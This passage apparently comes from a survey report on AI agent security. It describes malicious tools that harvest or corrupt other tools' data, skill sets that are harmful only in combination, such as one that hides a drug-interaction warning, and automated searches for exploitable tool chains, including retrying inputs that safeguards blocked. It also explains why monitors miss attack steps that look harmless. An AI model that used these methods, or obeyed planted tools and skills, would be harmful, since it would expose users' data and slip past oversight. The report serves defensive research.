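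*AgentHazard* measured how harm builds up over a session. In Claude Code, the attack success rate was 33.5% after the first step and rose to 48.3% as the evaluation included more steps. It rose from 29.9% to 68.1% in OpenClaw and from 23.5% to 72.1% in iFlow. A test that stopped after one step would have missed more than half of the successful attacks in OpenClaw and iFlow.

Models still differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking agents in simulated environments, instructions in outside content succeeded in 62.2% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 42.9% against GPT-5.4 and none against Claude Opus 4.6. When the attacker was the user, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in about one case in ten. These attacks had been optimised against GPT-5.1, so the zero doesn't show how Claude would fare against attacks developed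 for it.

### Tools that take or corrupt other tools' data

In the attacks described so far, the attacker misuses legitimate tools. A malicious supplier can instead offer a tool that inserts itself into other tools' work. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls this cross-tool harvesting and polluting. Harvesting means collecting data that other tools have handled, and polluting means corrupting what they receive or return.

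The agent must first call the malicious tool at the right moment. An attacker can achieve this by presenting the tool as help with something that another tool requires. For example, a popular tool for financial news requires a stock's ticker symbol, such as AAPL for Apple. Li, Cui and colleagues wrote a tool whose description says it turns company names into ticker symbols. Agents called it just before the news tool even when the model could already supply the symbol. Other malicious tools can be presented as checking data formats, explaining error messages or reviewing code before it runs.

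Tools usually can't read each other's results, but the model can, and it fills in whatever arguments a tool declares. In one of the team's examples, the user mentions a net worth of $3,000 and asks whether to buy Apple shares. The ticker tool declares an extra argument for the user's net worth, so the agent passes it the figure.

The same tool pollutes the answer by returning the symbol of a different company. The legitimate tools then look up the wrong company and find a share price of $36 instead of Apple's $230. The agent tells the user that this is a great price and recommends buying, even though every tool except the first has worked correctly. A malicious tool can also act after the others. For example, it can offer to validate financial data and raise a stock price by 10% in the process.

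Li, Cui and colleagues built a scanner to find out how many tools are vulnerable to this. It writes a malicious companion tool for a given tool and tests it on realistic tasks. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. The companion tool could insert itself before or after 75% of them. Of those, it could harvest data in 72% of cases and corrupt data in 68%.

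These experiments used models such as GPT-4o, and the rates may be lower today, but the underlying causes remain. Li, Cui and colleagues point out that models tend to call a tool even when they already know the answer, and that they choose tools by their descriptions without seeing the code. The team found MCP tools vulnerable for the same reason.

### Skills that are harmful only together

Many agents now also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, scripts and reference files for a particular kind of task. Marketplaces offer thousands of them, and security scanners typically check them one at a time before installation. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that spread a harmful change over several skills. They call a set of altered skills a skill cascading attack if each skill passes a scan on its own, the skills together cause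 harm on a realistic request, and undoing any one change removes the harm.

In one example, an agent uses three skills to review prescriptions. The first makes recently discontinued drugs less prominent in the patient's history. The second lowers the severity of interactions that involve those drugs, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. As a result, a warning about a dangerous interaction never reaches the doctor. The agent has deleted no files and sent no data to an outside party, so a defender who monitors only risky operations would find nothing wrong.

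In this example, each skill builds on what the previous one wrote into the model's context. In other cases, the skills work independently, and the harm appears only when their contributions are combined in the final output. Both kinds of attack require the victim to install several of the attacker's skills. The attacker can arrange this by offering them as a suite, which the victim approves all at once. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

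Zhu and colleagues used five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find plausible groups of skills on the marketplace ClawHub, alter them and test the result. Three experts then reviewed the candidates and kept only those that all three accepted. The final benchmark has 213 cases with an average of 3.25 skills each.

The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across eight models, each running in OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.5%, and GPT-5.4, at 80.6%. Like STAC's average, this one describes attacks that had already worked at least once. Still, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is far higher than its 0% for instructions in outside content. Users choose to install skills, so an agent has good reason to follow them.

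Scanning the skills individually hardly helped. Depending on the scanner, between 86.6% and 94.3% of the altered skills passed, compared with 91.3% to 96.8% of the originals. Scanners that checked all of a case's skills together still approved more than 80% of the altered sets and rejected more than 10% of the original ones. The changes are hard to spot because each has a plausible reason. In another case, an agent's investment memo recommended buying or holding shares in a company with 11 weeks of cash left. One skill had classified the warnings as regulatory disclosures, the next had given that category little weight, and the last had shortened the memo by leaving out low-weight items.

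Zhu and colleagues tested whether the harm came from the combination by restoring one or two of the original skills in attacks that had altered three. Restoring one skill lowered the success rate to between 13% and 18%, and restoring two brought it below 10%. When the skills depended on each other in sequence, restoring the first one lowered the success rate most.

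## How attackers and testers find a sequence that works

Attackers and testers can find a harmful sequence without trying all 312.5 million possible sequences of five calls. Most tools can't do serious damage by themselves, so they can start with the few that can, such as a tool that runs shell commands, and look for other tools that could supply its input. They then repeat the search for each of those tools until they reach text that a user or an outsider can write. The result is a tool chain from a source to a sink.

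*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an MCP server with two tools. `execute_command` runs shell commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. `write_file` saves text to disk. Someone looking for an attack who starts with `execute_command` will notice that it checks the text of the command but not the contents of any script the command runs. An attacker would therefore need a way to put a script on the disk, and `write_file` provides one.

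Working backwards from the sinks leaves far fewer sequences to check. Suppose an agent has 50 tools, ten of which are sinks, and each tool can take useful input from three others. There are then 10 × 3⁴ = 810 chains of five calls that end at a sink, or about one for every 386,000 possible five-call sequences. The number of chains still grows exponentially with length, but each extra call multiplies it by three instead of 50.

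The hard part is working out which tools can feed into which others. Code analysis programs normally follow calls from one function to another, but `write_file` never calls `execute_command`. The model connects them while the agent is running, so attackers and testers have to infer such links from what each tool accepts, returns and changes.

### ChainFuzzer's three stages

Wu and colleagues built ChainFuzzer, which automates this search when the tester can read the agent's source code. The name comes from fuzzing, which means testing software by running it many times with varied inputs until something goes wrong.

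ChainFuzzer first looks for sinks and the chains that lead to them. To find sinks, it applies the test described earlier to functions that run shell commands, execute program code, query databases, send network requests or fill in templates. To find chains, it links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, as when a search returns a web address and a download tool needs one. It links them indirectly if one saves something in a file or database that the other later reads or runs.

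These rules produce many pointless chains because so many tools accept and return plain text. A language model therefore discards chains that no realistic task would need. Wu and colleagues give the example of summarising a document and then creating a database index.

The next stage gets the agent to follow a chain. ChainFuzzer writes a step-by-step request, runs the agent and compares its trajectory with the intended chain. If they differ, a language model looks for the reason. The agent may have skipped a step, looked for a file that no earlier step had created, or passed text to a tool that needed a file path. ChainFuzzer rewrites only the part of the request that failed and tries again. It accepts a request once the agent follows the whole chain in five consecutive runs. In a sample of 200 chains, 9.5% of the first drafts met this standard, compared with 92.5% after repairs.

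Finally, ChainFuzzer tests whether an attacker could exploit the chain. It places a test input in the user's request or in outside content that one of the tools reads, and tries both if both are plausible. If the model's safeguards block the test, ChainFuzzer varies the input and tries again. This raised the success rate from 18.2% to 88.6% of trials in a sample of confirmed flaws.

The evidence needed for confirmation depends on the sink. For program code, database queries and templates, the test must produce a visible effect, such as a query returning rows it shouldn't. A network request must go to an internal address that outsiders can't normally reach. For shell commands, the test input only has to influence the command, even if it causes no damage.

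### What ChainFuzzer found and what it cost

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source applications. The agents in these applications used GPT-5.1, while ChainFuzzer itself used the older GPT-4o.

| | Total | Average per application |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 998 | 49.9 |
| Sink tools | 199 | 10.0 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 | 119.4 |
| Chains that the agent followed reliably | 2,213 | 110.7 |
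| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 | 18.3 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 | 15.1 |

Nineteen of the 20 applications had at least one vulnerability. ChainFuzzer confirmed about one vulnerability for every six chains that the agent could follow.

Shell commands accounted for 121 of the vulnerabilities, network requests for 97, program code for 79, database queries for 45 and templates for 23. Network requests were the only category in which outside content triggered more vulnerabilities than users did, by 53 to 44. Wu and colleagues attribute this to agents taking web addresses from the pages they read.

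The team also removed parts of ChainFuzzer to see how much each contributed. Without chain extraction, it found only 63 vulnerabilities, exactly the number that need a single tool. This result adds little to the split in the table, because a search that can't link tools will miss any vulnerability that requires more than one.

In the other two tests, ChainFuzzer found 96 vulnerabilities when it couldn't repair its requests and 132 when it couldn't vary blocked inputs. An attacker who has identified a possible chain may therefore still need a lot of work to turn it into a working attack.

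ChainFuzzer's search took 68 hours on one computer and used 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens. It averaged about 11 minutes and 331,000 tokens per vulnerability, and finding the first one in each application took 19 minutes on average. Counting only vulnerabilities that need several tools, it found 2.5 per million tokens.

The token count may be too low, however, because it works out to about 512 tokens per tool call, and a prompt with fifty tool descriptions would normally be much longer. The total may leave out much of what the tested agents had to read.

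### How much the 365 vulnerabilities show

The total overstates the danger for a person who runs an agent on their own laptop, because 225 of the vulnerabilities require a malicious user. Outside content triggered the other 140, or seven per application.

All 20 applications are open source, and ChainFuzzer needs the code to find sinks. The results therefore don't show how common such flaws are in commercial agents with private code, or how well the method would work without the code.

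The search also covers only classic software flaws. It would miss the destroyed patent application from the previous section, because deleting an archive isn't on its list of dangerous functions. It would also miss private code leaking through a pull request, because the request goes to GitHub rather than a forbidden internal address. Many of the most worrying combinations use tools as their developers intended, so a list of risky functions helps little in finding them.

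On the other hand, the list may include too much. ChainFuzzer can count a tool as a sink even if the tool's whole purpose is to run shell commands. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such tools because running commands is their expected behaviour. That study scanned 39,884 MCP server repositories for flaws inside single tools and confirmed only 106. The two studies tested different kinds of software, but the stricter definition probably explains part of the difference in their results.

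*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) also warns against treating every dangerous operation as a flaw. Cui found 23,866 sensitive operations in the code of 67 agent projects, but found evidence that an input could reach the operation in only 41% of cases. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours by running the software. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had safeguards that held under the test conditions. The 22 weren't a random sample, so the proportion is weak evidence about agents in general.

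### Chains that the search misses

Wu and colleagues checked ChainFuzzer's precision by examining ten candidate chains from each application by hand. Of the 740 links in these 200 chains, 714 were real, and 183 chains had no false links. The team didn't measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer had missed. Doing so would require a complete list of the chains in each application.

The search probably misses a fair number of usable chains. The language model that filters the candidates may discard chains that no ordinary task would need but that an attacker could still use. The search may also miss chains if its list of dangerous functions is too short. In a comparison on four agents in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an older program that recognised only three such functions found five of 20 known vulnerabilities.

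SCAN-MCP, a system by Zha and colleagues, uses a language model to judge whether one tool in each ordered pair on a server could supply input to the other or create a condition the other needs. The system then joins the pairs into chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end at a dangerous operation.

On a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP reported 20 chains, and analysts reproduced 19 of them in a sandbox. They also ran the last tool of each chain by itself, and this did not produce the same effect in any of the 19 cases. When the researchers switched off the filters that remove poorly supported findings, SCAN-MCP reported 96 chains, of which 27 were real. With the filters on, it had therefore missed at least eight real chains, about 30% of the 27. Finding those eight would have required checking 76 more chain reports and nearly 300 more single-tool reports.

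The true share of missed chains is probably higher, because a chain that both versions missed doesn't appear in either count. The limit of four tools may also exclude longer chains. Across all 10,121 servers in the study, 25.8% of the 8,422 reported chains had four tools, which suggests that longer ones exist.

Sun and colleagues could directly measure how often their system missed flaws inside single tools because they had 130 servers with known vulnerabilities. The system failed on ten (7.7%), all because it didn't cover the type of flaw involved. Wu and colleagues and Zha and colleagues had no comparable collection of known tool chains.

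### Other searches and what they yield

Wang and colleagues' TrustProbe applies a backward search much like ChainFuzzer's to agents that load skills. It starts at dangerous operations and traces the paths that lead to them through the agent's own code. These paths connect functions within a program, so they aren't tool chains in the sense used here.

For each path, TrustProbe writes a plausible skill that contains a unique marker. It installs the skill, runs the agent and checks whether the marker reaches the dangerous operation. It confirms a vulnerability only if there is also separate evidence of harm, such as a file the agent changed or disclosed. This is a higher standard than ChainFuzzer's for shell commands.

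TrustProbe found 1,566 candidate paths in 11 open-source agents and confirmed 104 vulnerabilities, about one for every 15 paths. Running the agents was essential, because the older program in the comparison, which only read the code, produced 333 reports, 328 of them false.

TrustProbe's campaign took 45.2 hours and used 11.08 million tokens, which cost $2.19. It found 9.4 vulnerabilities per million tokens, roughly three times ChainFuzzer's rate, but its token count excludes the tokens that the tested agents used. ChainFuzzer found more vulnerabilities per hour, 5.4 compared with TrustProbe's 2.3. The two systems used different models on different applications and required different evidence, so neither measure shows which is more efficient.

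Zha and colleagues instead report the cost of each step. On a server with 22 tools, SCAN-MCP cost about $0.0004 per ordered pair and $0.0015 per candidate chain. These figures cover the language model but not the analysts' work to reproduce the findings, which is likely the larger expense. Even so, a small company or a single attacker could afford any of these searches.

### What outsiders know and what defenders know

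The people who run an agent can list its tools, read its settings and usually its code, and see which accounts and data it can reach. They can also build a safe copy and watch every tool call. An outside attacker has to guess much of this. STAC succeeded far less often when the attacker saw only tool descriptions, though those tests used different tasks.

*ContextLeak* (2026), a study of malicious tools that steal an agent's context, assumes that a realistic attacker would know which agent product the victim uses but not which tools the victim has installed, what the victim has asked or what the conversation contains. The attacker can still run a copy of the same product and practise on invented users, so much of the trial and error can happen where the victim can't see it.

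Public tool descriptions can also help identify tools that could pass an attacker's text to the agent. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such tools with MCPSEC, a system that gives a language model only each tool's name, description and input format. Of 177 tools from 20 popular MCP servers, it flagged 143, including 94 of the 95 that the researchers confirmed by testing, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. Some of the other 49 may be false alarms, but the team couldn't safely test every tool.

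This finds places where an attacker's text can enter, but it doesn't find complete chains or show that a model would obey the text. It gives an outsider half of what a chain requires, and the descriptions of tools that send messages or run commands often point to the other half. Keeping a server's code private offers limited protection because agents still need descriptions of its tools to use them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that 16% of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry had no public code.

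*Exposed by Design* (2026) found weaknesses in authentication (checking who is connecting) on 380 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers. Depending on the weakness, an outsider may be able to go beyond reading tool descriptions and call the tools directly to see how they respond.

The gap is smallest for popular open-source agents. An attacker can download one of Wu and colleagues' 20 applications and run the same search on the same code. The attacker still can't see how a particular victim has set up the application, including any extra servers, the stored data and the approvals the agent needs.

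### Searching before release

Attackers and developers can use the same search method, so it matters who uses it first. A developer who runs the search before releasing an agent can fix the chains it finds before outsiders have access. After release, attackers can search too, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automated discovery could make malicious skills easier to build. Zha and colleagues recommend that developers include such a search in routine tests, and that marketplaces and company security teams run one whenever they add or update a server.

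Repeating the search when a tool is added needn't be expensive. With 50 tools, a system that examines ordered pairs has 2,450 to check. A 51st tool adds 100, because it could pass output to each of the other 50 or receive output from them. Checking the new pairs would cost about four cents at SCAN-MCP's price. A system that examined every sequence of five calls would have 32.5 million more to check. The pair-based system also has to search for chains again, because the new pairs may connect old tools into chains, but it can reuse its earlier judgements about the old pairs.

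The developer often can't search the combination of tools that matters most, because users connect servers from several suppliers after release and no supplier knows the full set. SCAN-MCP examines only chains within one server, so it would miss a chain that reads a message through one supplier's tool and runs a command through another's. The company or person who connects the servers is best placed to search for such chains, but may not have the code for every server.

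The evidence is also weakest for large sets of tools. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9% of the chains SCAN-MCP reported, but none of the 20 chains that analysts tried to reproduce came from these servers. The high precision in the sample may therefore not hold for the servers with the most possible tool combinations.

A search also protects users only if someone accepts responsibility for what it finds. Zha and colleagues found that a widely used browser tool could open an attacker's website, click its upload button and hand over a private file from the user's computer. Opening pages, clicking buttons and uploading files are all normal browser actions, and the vendor at first replied that the problem was outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, the vendor changed how the tool handles file uploads, and the sequence no longer worked.

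## When needing only one success favours the attacker

Security writers often argue that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* to predict that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can easily retry a failed attempt, but a single miss by a defender's detector can let an intruder in.

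The argument belongs to an older debate about whether attack or defence is easier. The political scientist Robert Jervis started the theory of this "offence-defence balance" in 1978 to explain when states go to war. On land, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. For computer networks, many people believe the attacker has the advantage. Lohn (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* and found nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, including the one-success argument, and nine for a defender's. After decades of debate, scholars lean towards an attacker's advantage but have reached no consensus.

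The strength of the argument that attackers need only one success depends on how often they can try, how many steps a success takes, and what they lose when an attempt fails.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

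1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost certainly do. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 5% across 1,000 attempts, the defender has to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, which is nearly 200 times lower.

When the success rate p is small, the number of attempts an attacker needs is roughly proportional to 1/p, so halving p about doubles the number of attempts. That is a real obstacle if each attempt takes a person a day, but not if a script can make thousands of attempts an hour.

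### Measured success rates over repeated attempts

AI companies now publish results for repeated prompt injection attempts, usually in a system card, which describes how they tested a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The last column of the table shows the formula's prediction from the success rate of a single attempt.

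| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

Persistence helps the attacker, but much less than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, 100 real attempts achieved about as much as 21 independent ones would have, and for Opus 4.6, 200 achieved about as much as eight.

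The setting mattered even more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface, the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, and additional safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%. If a company quotes a single success rate for a model, that rate may come from a very different deployment from the customer's.

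Newer models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, but this doesn't rule out a small success rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

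The risk implied by a reported success rate also depends on whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The models are far safer if 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked.

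Public competitions involve many more attempts. In one run by Gray Swan, participants attacked 50 agents from ten AI labs and caused 60,000 policy violations, such as posting passwords on social media. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the average at one violation every 25 chats. At that rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 chats.

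*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a later competition in which participants tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Auton AI News reports in *Agent Vulnerability Indirect Prompt Injection Competition Insights* that the highest success rates reached 8.5%.

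The fact that every model failed is not very informative by itself, because each model faced an average of about 21,000 attacks. Even a model that resisted all but one attack in 10,000 would have had an 88% chance of failing at least once. The attack success rates are more informative, although they average over skilled and unskilled participants.

### Why attempts aren't independent

Some targets are much easier to attack than others, and this alone can explain why repeated attempts achieve less than the formula predicts. If attacks always failed in half of a test's scenarios and succeeded 9.4% of the time in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%, the same as for Opus 4.5. After 100 attempts, however, the attacker would have succeeded in only about 50% of the scenarios, because attacks in the rest always fail.

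Attempts also resemble one another. If an agent ignores a forged message from the IT department, it will probably ignore ten rewordings of it for the same reason, so an attacker makes faster progress by trying a different idea.

However, attackers can learn from failure, which raises their chances on later attempts. For example, ChainFuzzer's tests succeeded far more often once it varied the inputs that a model's safeguards had blocked.

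Successes are connected too. Zou reports that 15% to 50% of successful attacks on one model also work on others. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it against people whose agents run on another. If many agents share a weakness, an attacker is less likely to get into at least one of them than the formula suggests, but a single discovery lets them into more agents at once.

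The formula is therefore most useful for comparing defences. It doesn't give a reliable forecast for a particular agent, and measuring the success rate for one attempt can't replace testing many attempts.

### An intruder has to pass every step

The opposing argument is that a single success often requires several smaller ones, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack. Lohn gives the example of an intruder who must contact a computer without triggering the firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus program, and send out data without triggering a system that looks for unusual activity.

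If a defender catches each step with probability d, independently of the others, an attack with n steps goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ

If an attack takes five steps and the defender has a 20% chance of catching each one, 33% of attacks get through. If the chance is 50%, only 3% do. A defender can therefore stop most attacks even when each detector is mediocre.

Some attacks depend on a single step. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used web security software that let attackers read other users' private information directly from a server. The server existed to give users access to their own data, so there were few other defences to get through. An email agent that can read private messages and send new ones is similarly exposed, because an attacker has to get only one message past the model.

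Repeated attempts and multiple steps pull in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on what happens after a failure. Take the attack that gets through 3% of the time. If the attacker can repeat it freely, 100 independent attempts give a 96% chance of success. But suppose each failure carries a chance b that the defender shuts the attacker out for good, for example by closing the account or blocking the method. If q is the success rate of one attack, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

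q / (q + (1 − q) × b)

| Chance that a failure shuts the attacker out | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

Catching attacks only delays the attacker unless the defender also shuts them out. Doing so after half of the failures keeps most of the benefit of having five steps.

### Why harmless-looking steps weaken this defence

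Compositional attacks undermine this argument because most of their steps look like ordinary work. A detector that examines one call at a time can't distinguish an attacker's request to read a file from an employee's, so it will flag both at about the same rate.

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of harmless-looking tool calls. An attack made of five such calls then gets through 90% of the time. Locking the attacker out after half of the failed attempts barely helps, because so few attempts fail. An attacker who keeps retrying until locked out still eventually succeeds in 95% of cases.

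A stricter detector doesn't solve the problem, because to catch half of the attack steps that look exactly like ordinary work, it would have to flag half of the ordinary work too.

The attacks that Li, He and colleagues built with STAC are slightly easier to catch, because only the steps before the last are meant to look harmless. If a detector has a 2% chance of catching each of the first four steps and a 50% chance of catching the last, 46% of attacks get through. The defender has five chances to catch each attack, but most detections come at the last step. In some attacks, such as the example of the altered prescription skills, no single step looks dangerous.

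A monitor may also miss several steps for the same reason. The formula for several steps assumes that misses are independent, but if the same language model reviews every call, whatever led it to approve the first may lead it to approve the rest. In the extreme case, a monitor with a 50% chance of catching each step catches either all five or none, so half of the attacks get through instead of 3%. Another monitor therefore helps most if it checks something different, such as where the data came from.

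### What a failure costs the attacker

Lohn accepts that attackers can often repeat an attack until it works, but notes that a failed attempt can reveal their methods or the servers they use, which makes the next attempt harder. Defenders also share what they learn, so an attack on one company can lead to better protection at others. Each further attempt also gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

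Time can favour either side. If an attacker has a deadline, a few delays, such as lockouts after several wrong passwords, may be enough to make them miss it. But slow repairs give attackers more chances to succeed. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. An attacker who made one independent attempt a day, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in that time.

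Whether one success is enough also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to stay inside a system has to succeed again each time the defender finds and removes them. An attacker who hides instructions in an agent's memory likewise needs them to survive every clean-up until the agent acts on them. But stealing a password or a confidential document takes only one success, and the defender can't undo the theft by removing the attacker afterwards.

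AI could change these conditions by letting attackers make more attempts in the same time. Lohn points out that defenders would then have to stop a larger share of attacks just to keep the number of intrusions constant.

The effect of better AI on the search for weaknesses is less clear. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weaker attacking AI that finds a thousand. If both search at random, the attacker may still find something the defender missed. If the defender has fixed 99.9% of the weaknesses attackers are likely to find, a thousand independent discoveries have a 63% chance of including at least one it missed. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does and more, the defender will already have fixed every weakness the attacker finds.

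Guo and colleagues suspect that randomness in AI systems will lead attackers and defenders to find different flaws. Developers can reduce this risk by searching tool chains for flaws before release, but only for the tools they know about.

### Results from attack-and-defence contests

Contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time offer a more direct test. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable servers. Each team had one agent defending its own server and another attacking the opponent's, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its server's normal services stopped working.

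The 23 matches produced 46 results for attack and 46 for defence:

| Outcome | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| The attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| The defender repaired at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| The defender did so and kept all services available | 23.9% |
| The defender did so, kept all services available and prevented any intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when repairing one vulnerability counted as success. When success also required keeping the services running, the difference disappeared. Some defending agents broke the server by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability. Balassone and colleagues conclude that an attacker's advantage isn't inevitable.

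The strictest measure understates how well the defenders kept intruders out. Attackers got into only 13 of the 46 servers. Most of the other 33 don't count towards the 15.2%, because the defender either repaired nothing or disrupted a service. In some cases the attacker may simply have failed to find a way in.

The contest also gave the defenders some help. They had full administrative access to their servers, while the attackers knew only an address. The 15-minute limit prevented the persistence that the one-success argument relies on, and multi-stage attacks often ran out of time. People had to redirect some of the agents, and Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model.

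The 46 results don't establish that the two sides were equal, either. If success means initial access for attackers and a repair that kept every service running for defenders, the data are compatible with anything from a 22-point advantage for attackers to a 14-point advantage for defenders. The contest also doesn't show how well a defender would recognise a harmful combination of permitted calls, because the servers had conventional software flaws.

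A follow-up suggests that defenders benefit from knowing what attackers know. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had a language model turn the agents' logs into an attack graph, a map of the steps that could lead to a successful attack. They calculated which routes mattered most and gave the agents a short summary. A team whose attacker and defender shared one graph won 55% of matches, compared with 15% for a team whose attacker and defender had separate graphs. The result comes from a single exercise, but it fits the argument that defenders should search their own systems for tool chains.

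### When testing and repair are enough

A defender who has months instead of minutes can keep finding and repairing weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when this eventually stops every attack. They consider a system with N possible attacks and a defender who tests it in rounds. The defence becomes complete if three conditions hold:

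- In each round, testing has at least a fixed chance ε of finding any given attack that still works.
- The defender repairs every attack found before the next round.
- Later changes never undo an earlier repair.

The proof applies the arithmetic of repeated attempts to the defender. A particular attack survives t rounds of testing with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives is therefore at most

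N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

This approaches zero as testing continues. To be at least 95% sure of having covered everything, the defender needs at most ln(N / 0.05) / ε rounds, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The number of attacks has little effect on this limit. If ε is 1%, covering the 2,388 candidate chains that ChainFuzzer extracted would take at most 1,078 rounds, and covering all 312.5 million five-call sequences of 50 tools would take at most 2,256.

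To keep ε at 1% with randomly chosen tests, the defender would have to try more than three million of the 312.5 million sequences in every round. If the defender runs only one random test per round, ε falls to one in 312.5 million and the limit rises to about seven billion rounds, which would take more than 220 years at one test per second.

The defender's task is far easier when each repair stops many related attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in 50 families of 20, and each round tests one attack at random. If each repair stops only the attack tested, stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If each repair stops the whole family, it takes about 225. For tool chains, a defender might do this by changing a tool that every chain in a family uses, instead of blocking each chain separately.

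Majumdar and Chavan also show that some of the conditions can be weaker. Repairs may sometimes fail, as long as each has a reasonable chance of working and a failed one does no damage. The chance of finding an attack may also fall over time, provided it doesn't fall too quickly. If it is 1/t in round t, the defender will still find the attack eventually, but if it is 1/t², the defender may never find it.

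### Where real defences fall short of the conditions

A test that always misses the same attack fails the first condition, however often the defender repeats it. SCAN-MCP, for example, might discard the same real chains every time, and it never examines chains that span several servers. Another method can find the attacks that such a test misses, but only if the defender uses it often enough. Learning from actual incidents also helps, but only after the first victim has been harmed.

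The second condition fails when nobody accepts responsibility for a repair, as first happened with the browser tool that could hand over private files. The third can fail whenever a supplier updates a tool or a company retrains its model. Majumdar and Chavan suggest checking every update against a growing list of known attacks that the system must block and a list of harmless requests that it must allow. An update has to pass both, so a developer can't satisfy the check by blocking everything.

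An agent that keeps gaining tools is harder to defend, because new attacks appear while the defender is still blocking old ones. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender can still block each attack eventually, but may never have all of them blocked at once. For example, if the defender blocks one attack a day and one new attack appears each day, every attack can eventually be blocked, but another is always open. Eventual protection isn't enough, because an attacker needs only one attack that is open today.

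### When an attacker decides not to try

The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's work is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after observing it. The defender first decides how much to invest in finding flaws and in repairing the system after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw.

Let m be the rate at which the defender finds and removes a flaw before an attack, and μ the rate at which the defender ends a successful attack. The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside the system, finds flaws at a rate r per unit of effort, and pays c for each unit of effort. Attacking isn't worthwhile if

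m × μ ≥ v × r / c

In Majumdar and Chavan's main numerical example, the right-hand side is 4. If m and μ are both 1, the attacker finds it worthwhile to search and succeeds half the time. Doubling only m lowers the success rate to 29%. Doubling both m and μ removes the incentive to attack, even though the defender hasn't fixed every flaw.

Stopping all attacks in this way may cost the defender more than it saves. Faster repair can still be worth paying for if attacks continue. In one case with inexpensive attacks, the attacker had a 58% chance of success under each of two investment plans, but the plan that included faster repair cut the expected time the attacker spent inside from 0.58 to 0.25 time units.

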